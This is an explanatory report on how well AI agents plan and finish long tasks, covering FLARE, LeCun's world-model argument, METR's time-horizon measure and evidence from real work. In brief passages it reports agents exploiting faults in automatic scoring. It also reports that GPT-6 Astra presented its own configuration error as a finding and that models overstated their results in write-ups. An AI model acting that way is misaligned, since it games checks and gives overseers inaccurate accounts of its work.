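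In the shop example, keeping the price at £10 in November earns £240 that month and cutting it to £8 earns £140, so the step-by-step agent keeps it at £10. If the cut would also bring 30 extra sales in December, at £6 profit each, its total would rise to £320, and an agent that looks one month further would cut the price. Considering more options at once doesn't help. Beam search, a common method, keeps only a few partial plans that look best so far. If enough other plans look better in November, it discards the price cut before counting December's profit.

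Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that for any score of this kind, there are situations in which the agent gets no reward while a good plan would get an arbitrarily large one. In some of those situations, an agent that looked one step ahead would find the best plan. However, the proof relies on a score that ignores later rewards, and a model could learn scores that anticipate them. Limited foresight causes a similar problem, because an agent that looks three steps ahead can't foresee a reward at the tenth.

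In the main experiments, an agent answers multi-step questions by moving through a network of facts, for instance from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The network always contains a path to the answer, and the agent can see where each link goes, so any failure comes from its choices. The researchers also built traps, links that look promising but lead nowhere useful. The step-by-step agent took the trap at its first move 56% of the time, and after its first mistake it recovered in only 5% of cases. When the researchers forced a correct first move, the methods did about equally well.

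Their remedy, FLARE, has the language model imagine short sequences of actions, by default three steps long, and compare how they turn out. It credits each result to the first action that led there, takes the best first action and then plans again from the new position. First-move traps fell to 18%, and recovery rose to 30%. Averaged over four models and two agent designs, accuracy on the three sets of questions changed as follows:

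| Set of questions | Step by step | Beam search | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 59.8% | 63.3% | 71.8% |
| WebQSP | 78.2% | 81.8% | 89.9% |
| GrailQA | 76.5% | 79.0% | 87.8% |

With FLARE, the small model Llama 3.1 8B often matched or beat the much larger GPT-4o working step by step. So in 2026 developers could still make an agent a good deal better at planning by changing how it uses its model, without training a better one.

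The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama, all of them old by late 2026. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they act, and can compare alternatives and drop bad ones as they do so, so "step by step" in this sense may not describe them well. The paper itself contains some evidence of this. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, FLARE raised an agent's success rate from 61% to 78%, but an agent that reasoned before acting and was trained with reinforcement learning reached 77% without FLARE's search. Developers now train leading models in a similar way, so part of FLARE's advantage has probably gone.

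FLARE's task was also easier because the links in the network never changed, so its predictions were accurate. The shop owner has no such network, and if the predictions about December are wrong, searching through them more thoroughly would still lead to the wrong price.

### LeCun's argument and world models trained on video

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks language models are the wrong starting point for planning. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a machine that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions, then searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result. He argues that text can't supply such a model, because people and animals learn how the world works mostly by watching it and acting in it.

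LeCun also argues that small errors accumulate in language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a small chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e were one in a thousand, an answer of 5,000 tokens would stay on course less than 1% of the time.

Current results count heavily against the argument about errors, because AI systems now complete mathematical work far longer than LeCun's formula would allow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks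 every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). LeCun's formula treats every error as permanent, but models often notice a mistake and go back. In mathematics a proof checker also rejects every false step, help that a shop owner doesn't get.

The claim that language models have no world model is harder to test. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that an agent that succeeds at enough varied, many-step goals has a model of its environment, wherever it learned that model. Small interactive games without instructions are a useful test because the player has to discover what each action does. ARC Prize, which tests reasoning on unfamiliar problems, lists a score of 99.95% for GPT-6 in September 2026, apparently on its set of such games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 35%. But those games are small.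 Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested models on repeated plays of a complex game, Earthborne Rangers, and as of July found little sign that they learned from experience, which fits LeCun's view better.

Developers have also built the kind of system he recommends. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues at Meta trained a model on over a million hours of internet video, and then on fewer than 62 hours of video from robot arms. It could then control arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. Before each movement, the system predicted the results of many possible actions and chose the action whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. To pick up an object and put it somewhere else, it also needed pictures of the intermediate stages, so people had done some of the planning.

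Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap extended the idea to much longer tasks in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). They trained an agent to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. The agent practised only inside a world model learned from recorded play. Reaching a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent succeeded in a small share of its attempts.

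Realistic video doesn't guarantee correct causal predictions. In Gong and colleagues' driving test, GPT-5 answered 49% of all questions correctly, but only 21% of those about what would happen if the car did something else, such as turning left for three seconds. Some systems did better when they were also given a world model's predicted video, though how much better depended on the world model's design. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

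Most of this work predicts how objects will move, often over a few seconds. Robots need such predictions, but the shop's sales next December depend on customers' habits and a competitor's plans, which cameras don't record. People write about those things, so text may be the better source for plans in business or politics.

### Getting it right every time

Most of the scores so far are averages, which don't show whether a system would give the same answer if asked again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with an exam they built at Google of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the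 exam concentrates on known weaknesses.

The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on every variant in a family of questions, across repeated tries, the average for those five fell to 86%. Each of the five could solve every family at least once when given several attempts, so they had the ability but applied it inconsistently.

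Only 8 of the 544 questions test causal or counterfactual reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. The exam thus provides evidence about consistency in general but little about causal reasoning. Still, staying consistent is a large part of the difficulty of carrying out a long plan, because occasional lapses add up over many steps.

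## How long a task can AI systems complete?

GPT-2, a leading language model of 2019, could do software tasks that take a person about two seconds. By November 2026 the best AI agents could complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week. Both figures come from METR's time horizon, which measures how long the tasks an agent can complete would take a human. The horizon has grown very fast in every reanalysis of the data. Its exact length at any moment is much less certain, and it is much shorter when the agent has to succeed nearly every time.

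### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and achieving a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

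METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts at each task. For example, if two successful attempts took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. If METR has no usable human time for a task, a researcher estimates one.

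Agents then attempt each task several times (about eight in the original study), and a program scores each attempt as a success or failure. METR's staff also check suspicious successes, in case the agent exploited a fault in the scoring instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR writes the same curve as a logistic function of log h − log t, so p depends on the ratio of t to h rather than their difference.

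Suppose an agent attempts three tasks ten times each. It completes a one-hour task eight times, a four-hour task five times and a sixteen-hour task twice. Its odds of success (successes divided by failures) are 4, 1 and ¼. In METR's formula, the odds equal (h/t)^β, where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Here h is four hours, and β is 1 because the odds fall to a quarter when the task is four times as long. The agent's 80% horizon is one hour.

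METR's formula for the horizon at any success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). If the agent in the example had a steeper curve, with β = 2, its 80% horizon would be two hours.

Real results never lie exactly on the curve, so a program searches for the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble many others in the suite, so 20 variations on one puzzle don't dominate the result. To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date. A straight line on this chart means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

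### Results from 2019 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). OpenAI's o3 was well above this trend in early 2025, which suggested that progress was speeding up.

In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The first four rows below use this version, and the last gives Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured with the same tasks soon afterwards:

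| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

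Time Horizon 1.1 put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. Part of this difference comes from the change in tasks rather than faster progress. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. But even the old tasks showed faster growth after 2023 than over the whole period since 2019, which had a doubling time of 196 days.

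The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model would fail. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the results could not rule out a much longer horizon. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) wrote that it had to build much longer tasks. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

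METR introduced the longer tasks on 20 November 2026 in its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Summarizing the main results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Because the tasks have changed, comparing the working week with Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives only a rough idea of progress during the year.

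Small differences in doubling time have a large effect on yearly growth. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold in a year if they double every seven months, sevenfold if they double every 131 days, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months.

### The cost of reliability

An agent with a 50% horizon of a working week still fails at about half of the tasks of that length, perhaps just because small error rates compound. An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

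Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one day would complete a two-day task 25% of the time and a three-day task 12.5% of the time.

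In this model, the horizon at success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5. If we take a working week as 40 hours, and assume that leading models reach it at METR's usual 50% rate, the model gives:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 13 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6 hours |
| 98% | 0.029 | 70 minutes |
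| 99% | 0.0145 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 3.5 minutes |

An agent that can do a week's work half the time can thus do only about half an hour's work with 99% reliability. As horizons grow, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. That delay is between three and a half and four years if horizons double every seven months, or 22 months if they double every 3.6 months.

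Measured 80% horizons have been shorter than the model predicts. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures, which predate the January revision. The 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 follows from METR's analysis of its own method.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
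| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes |

The measured 80% horizon fell from a quarter of the 50% horizon to a tenth. If the same range applies to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon is between 4 and 10 hours, so the 13 hours in the earlier table is too high.

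One reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent can do half of all 12-hour tasks but not the other half, it succeeds half the time, but chance has little effect on whether it completes a given task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when an AI system attempts a task several times, all its attempts have the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. To reach 80% success, such an agent needs tasks short enough that it can do most of them, and these may be much shorter than 12 hours.

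The other reason is that agents sometimes fail at very easy tasks, and the curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter everywhere. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it always succeeded at tasks of under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

No one has measured a 99% horizon. METR says that doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The horizon can't be calculated reliably from existing data either, because the result depends on the model used. For Claude Opus 4.6, Ord's model implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's curve implies about 20 seconds. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown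 at similar rates.

### Recovering from mistakes

In Ord's model, any failed step ruins the task, so it describes an agent that seldom repairs its mistakes. People seem to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would have halved every hour and a half, falling below 1% at 12 hours. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier errors. He also suggests that the pattern may arise because the data combine people of different abilities, and the most able keep succeeding at lengths where the others fail.

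AI agents have become better at recovering from failed actions. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4's most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed, which caused 12 of its failures but only 2 of o1's. Giving up too early rose from 8 failures to 16, and poor planning or choice of tools rose from 4 to 6. Bad plans remained a common cause of failure even though o1 was much better at noticing dead ends. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so these numbers don't show that its planning was worse.

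### Few long tasks

An agent's horizon depends heavily on its results on tasks near the limit of its ability, and METR has had few such tasks for the newest models. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the best models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and that the original suite had just 14 tasks in that range. It argues that this is too few to support large conclusions about the future of AI.

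METR largely agrees about individual readings and considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When it left out the 15% or so of tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

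METR's defence of the trend is stronger. If the tasks in a suite are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the doubling time hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope of the line than in any point on it. This defence has limits, since METR's January 2026 revision cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

### Uncertain human times

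METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the length of the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three. A task is more likely to be among the longest if its recorded time is too high, so the best models' horizons are probably too long. Correcting for this might shorten them by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

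Other errors work in the opposite direction. METR counts only successful human attempts, although failed attempts are evidence that a task is harder than the successful times suggest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular, which could change the doubling time. This possible bias remains untested.

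The measured length of a task depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. METR therefore advises readers to interpret a horizon as the time needed by a new recruit or freelancer who doesn't know the project. If the same ratio held for longer work, someone who knew the project well could do a newcomer's 40-hour task in about two to eight hours.

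### The shape of the curve

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, estimating each task's difficulty from how often each system had solved it. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rose fairly steadily with length among shorter and longer tasks. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

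This mostly affects models from GPT-4's generation, whose horizons fell within the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and for the strongest systems their curves are nearly the same as the simpler ones. They also calculated each system's general ability at the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore accurately show growing ability even where its hours and minutes are misleading.

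Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch among tasks that take weeks. If there is, horizons could jump from a week to a month with little improvement in the underlying ability. A steep stretch would instead make horizons grow more slowly for the same improvement.

Other modelling choices affect the trend less than they affect estimates for individual models. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It then tried a range of other curves, and the reasonable ones lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. When METR also allowed for errors in the human times, four different curves put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, compared with the official 12 hours. That is a big difference for anyone deciding what to delegate to the model, but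 at a doubling time of 131 days it amounts to three or four months of progress.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes two more serious criticisms. The first is that several kinds of growth fit the data equally well, including steady exponential growth, accelerating growth and growth that eventually levels off. METR replies that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. This counts against some of the alternatives but doesn't rule out mild acceleration, which would greatly change any date forecast from the trend.

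Moss's second criticism is that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold because it ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. If so, the true 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 would be around 7 minutes. An error that large seems unlikely. Nguyen and Fithian's model allows for such differences, and it gives the strongest systems nearly the same success curves as simpler models that don't. METR's own tests suggest that its 80% horizons are, if anything, too short.

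### Beyond software

Critics have pointed out that nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR responded by applying the same method to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed greatly. In preliminary results, horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and driving were roughly as long as those for software. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about 100 times shorter. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a system with a horizon of a working week in software could have a horizon of minutes in another occupation.

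In some fields the measure doesn't work at all, because tasks that take people longer aren't reliably harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between the time people needed to answer questions about videos and AI's success on them. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of labour-market tasks.

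The pace of progress can vary even within software. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the SWE-bench time estimates, which are for an engineer who already knows the code, are too low for the easier problems, which would make progress look faster than it was.

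Another limitation is that a program must be able to score every task. Developers can train models intensively on such tasks, because the same automatic checks can show when a model has succeeded. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse at messier tasks than at cleaner ones of the same length, but their results improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that progress on clean tasks carries over to messy ones, with a delay. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically, and METR later found that agents do substantially worse when the scoring covers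 the whole result instead of only what a program can check. The November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker at these than at coding. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that time horizons in real research work are also far shorter than the trend implies.

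## Do test results carry over to real decisions and real work?

Agents do worse at real work than METR's tests suggest. By late 2026, evidence of this had come from AI companies' own research, paid freelance projects, and small businesses that agents ran for months. The shortfall is greatest when an agent has to succeed nearly every time, or has to decide what is worth doing instead of carrying out a clear instruction. Some of the shortfall comes from differences in how people measure task length, so the most dramatic comparisons probably overstate it.

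### Delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI estimates how often coding agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them in their daily work. It published new estimates in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, in October agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

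Both the outcomes and the task lengths are estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes the method the company used in September. An AI agent classified tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI grouped them by the estimated time a human would take. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably overstates the agents' success rate, because success is hardest to establish in open-ended work, where agents tend to do worst. OpenAI updated the method for the November report and applied the new version to both March and October.

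Success rates also varied widely around the average. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users).

With a spread this wide, a change in the mix of tasks can look like improvement. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of researchers' requests with inference making up the rest, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% even though the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected its figures. Those changes could also have hidden some progress, since researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time, according to the September post. The doubling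 since March is therefore good evidence that agents improved, but only weak evidence of the size of the improvement.

The work researchers keep for themselves matters more for long-horizon planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research activity, and high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of it in August. People set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts that researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgement. The researchers said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

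Agents can be valuable long before they are reliable. In a survey of 101 people for the same report, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. These researchers can check an agent's work and correct it as it goes. OpenAI reported in its September post that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

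### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

METR's curve can turn OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of their limits, the results are:

| Month in 2026 | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
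| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are very rough, since they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data.

Naam, a technology writer, makes a similar comparison in much more detail. He estimates that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on benchmarks. His central estimate for work inside OpenAI is 133 times shorter, which works out to about 12 minutes. His estimate for Google, based on the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, is 177 times shorter, or about 9 minutes.

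Those ratios compare the best model from any company with the models that OpenAI and Google were using. When Naam matches the models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times the workplace horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that his benchmark horizons are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rather than measured directly, so a poor conversion could produce a gap that doesn't exist. The ECI is a single score for a model's general ability that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. METR's own results suggest that the conversion isn't the main problem. They imply an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 10 hours for leading models, which is 20 to 50 times the 12 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's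 ratio of 33 is within that range.

A ratio of 33 still doesn't mean that agents are 33 times worse at real work. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. A small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in ability. Time horizons have the same problem, and both workplace horizons fall within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. If work at OpenAI has a similar stretch, a slight improvement could raise the 80% horizon there from 12 minutes to half an hour.

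Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents do at work. Such a lead could help explain why the ratio is higher with the best model (133) than with matched models (33), but it can't explain the 33. Public benchmarks showed little sign of a large lead in the early autumn. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

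Outsiders can't easily check how well agents do inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI had probably sped up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other AI developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants all AI companies to publish data like OpenAI's.

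The last objection is that some delegated tasks were impossible. METR checks that its tasks work, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there or to reproduce a result that was wrong. If a fifth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, the agents' October success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and about 44%, and the implied 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 16. That would cut Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12. A fifth is probably too high, since agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks, but even a tenth would raise the horizon to 26 minutes. But doing real work well includes recognising when a task can't be done, and an agent that spends a day on an impossible task has made a planning mistake that METR's tests would rarely reveal.

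Familiarity with the project isn't on Naam's list, but it may matter more than any of these differences. METR's task lengths are for newcomers to a project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. If OpenAI's estimates are for people like its own researchers, who know their projects well, most of the gap could come from this difference, and a ratio of 33 would shrink to between 2 and 7. The ordinary variation between people that ErnestScribbler studied is far too small to explain the gap.

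If this explanation is right, METR's trend is more accurate than it seemed, but the agents are no more useful to OpenAI. A researcher deciding whether to delegate a job judges the agent against their own speed, not a newcomer's. Newcomers are slower because they don't know what the team has already tried or why the code looks as it does, and agents start most jobs without that knowledge too.

So Naam is right that METR's hours don't measure the length of job that agents can reliably do in an office. His ratios are weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because the 80% horizon depends heavily on impossible tasks and a few failures at short ones, and seven months is a short period for judging a trend. At 50% success, the same data show agents improving quickly.

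### Work that calls for judgement

METR had noticed a gap between clear tasks and open-ended ones before OpenAI published its figures. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if their progress was easy to check. Examples include rewriting an existing program and finding security flaws. Agents did much worse when they needed strategic judgement or had to predict what an adversary would do, both of which a shop owner must do when setting prices against a competitor.

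That month, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that had been too hard for every public model METR had tested before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model showed poor judgement about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. Because these choices come before most of the planning, an agent that pursues the wrong measure can carry out every later step perfectly and still produce something useless.

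In one judgement task in METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Press accounts differ on whether any of them was useful. Newsroom America, which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

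Designing a useful test is a demanding standard that many human researchers would also fail. It is close to long-horizon planning because the designer has to predict how future models will behave, what a high or low score would show, and whether the answer will still matter when the test is ready.

Epoch AI tried something similar with its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee, and the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the same work from a person.

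The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what those models could do.

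That was a mistake about cause and effect. GPT-6 Astra should have considered whether the models would have answered if it had set a higher limit, which is a counterfactual question. Leading models get more than 90% of some counterfactual questions right when asked directly in a test, but here the agent had to notice, unprompted, that its own choice might be the cause. A shop agent with the same weakness might set its prices too high, sell very little and conclude that nobody in the town wants its goods.

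Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from its trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but the average score then understates how much of the job agents can handle. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard for employees.

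Agents have also struggled to come up with new research methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Even after experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still didn't fully match it. The comparison is rather unfair to the models, because Epoch picked a human method that had worked, and most human attempts to invent one fail. But the test includes a part of planning that most benchmarks leave out, which is thinking of the options.

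Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people who cite such results confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, and he expects models to carry over skills from tasks with clear answers. He sees fast progress almost everywhere, including on LMCA, a test with over a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. He grants that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average.

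METR's earlier finding that agents improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks supports Todd's view, but a program scored both kinds of task. People score the judgement tasks at METR and Epoch, but those tasks are too new to show a rate of progress. If Todd is right about the delay, a forecast based on coding could be right about coding but still two years too early for decisions about what to build.

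### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) shows much faster progress on real work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

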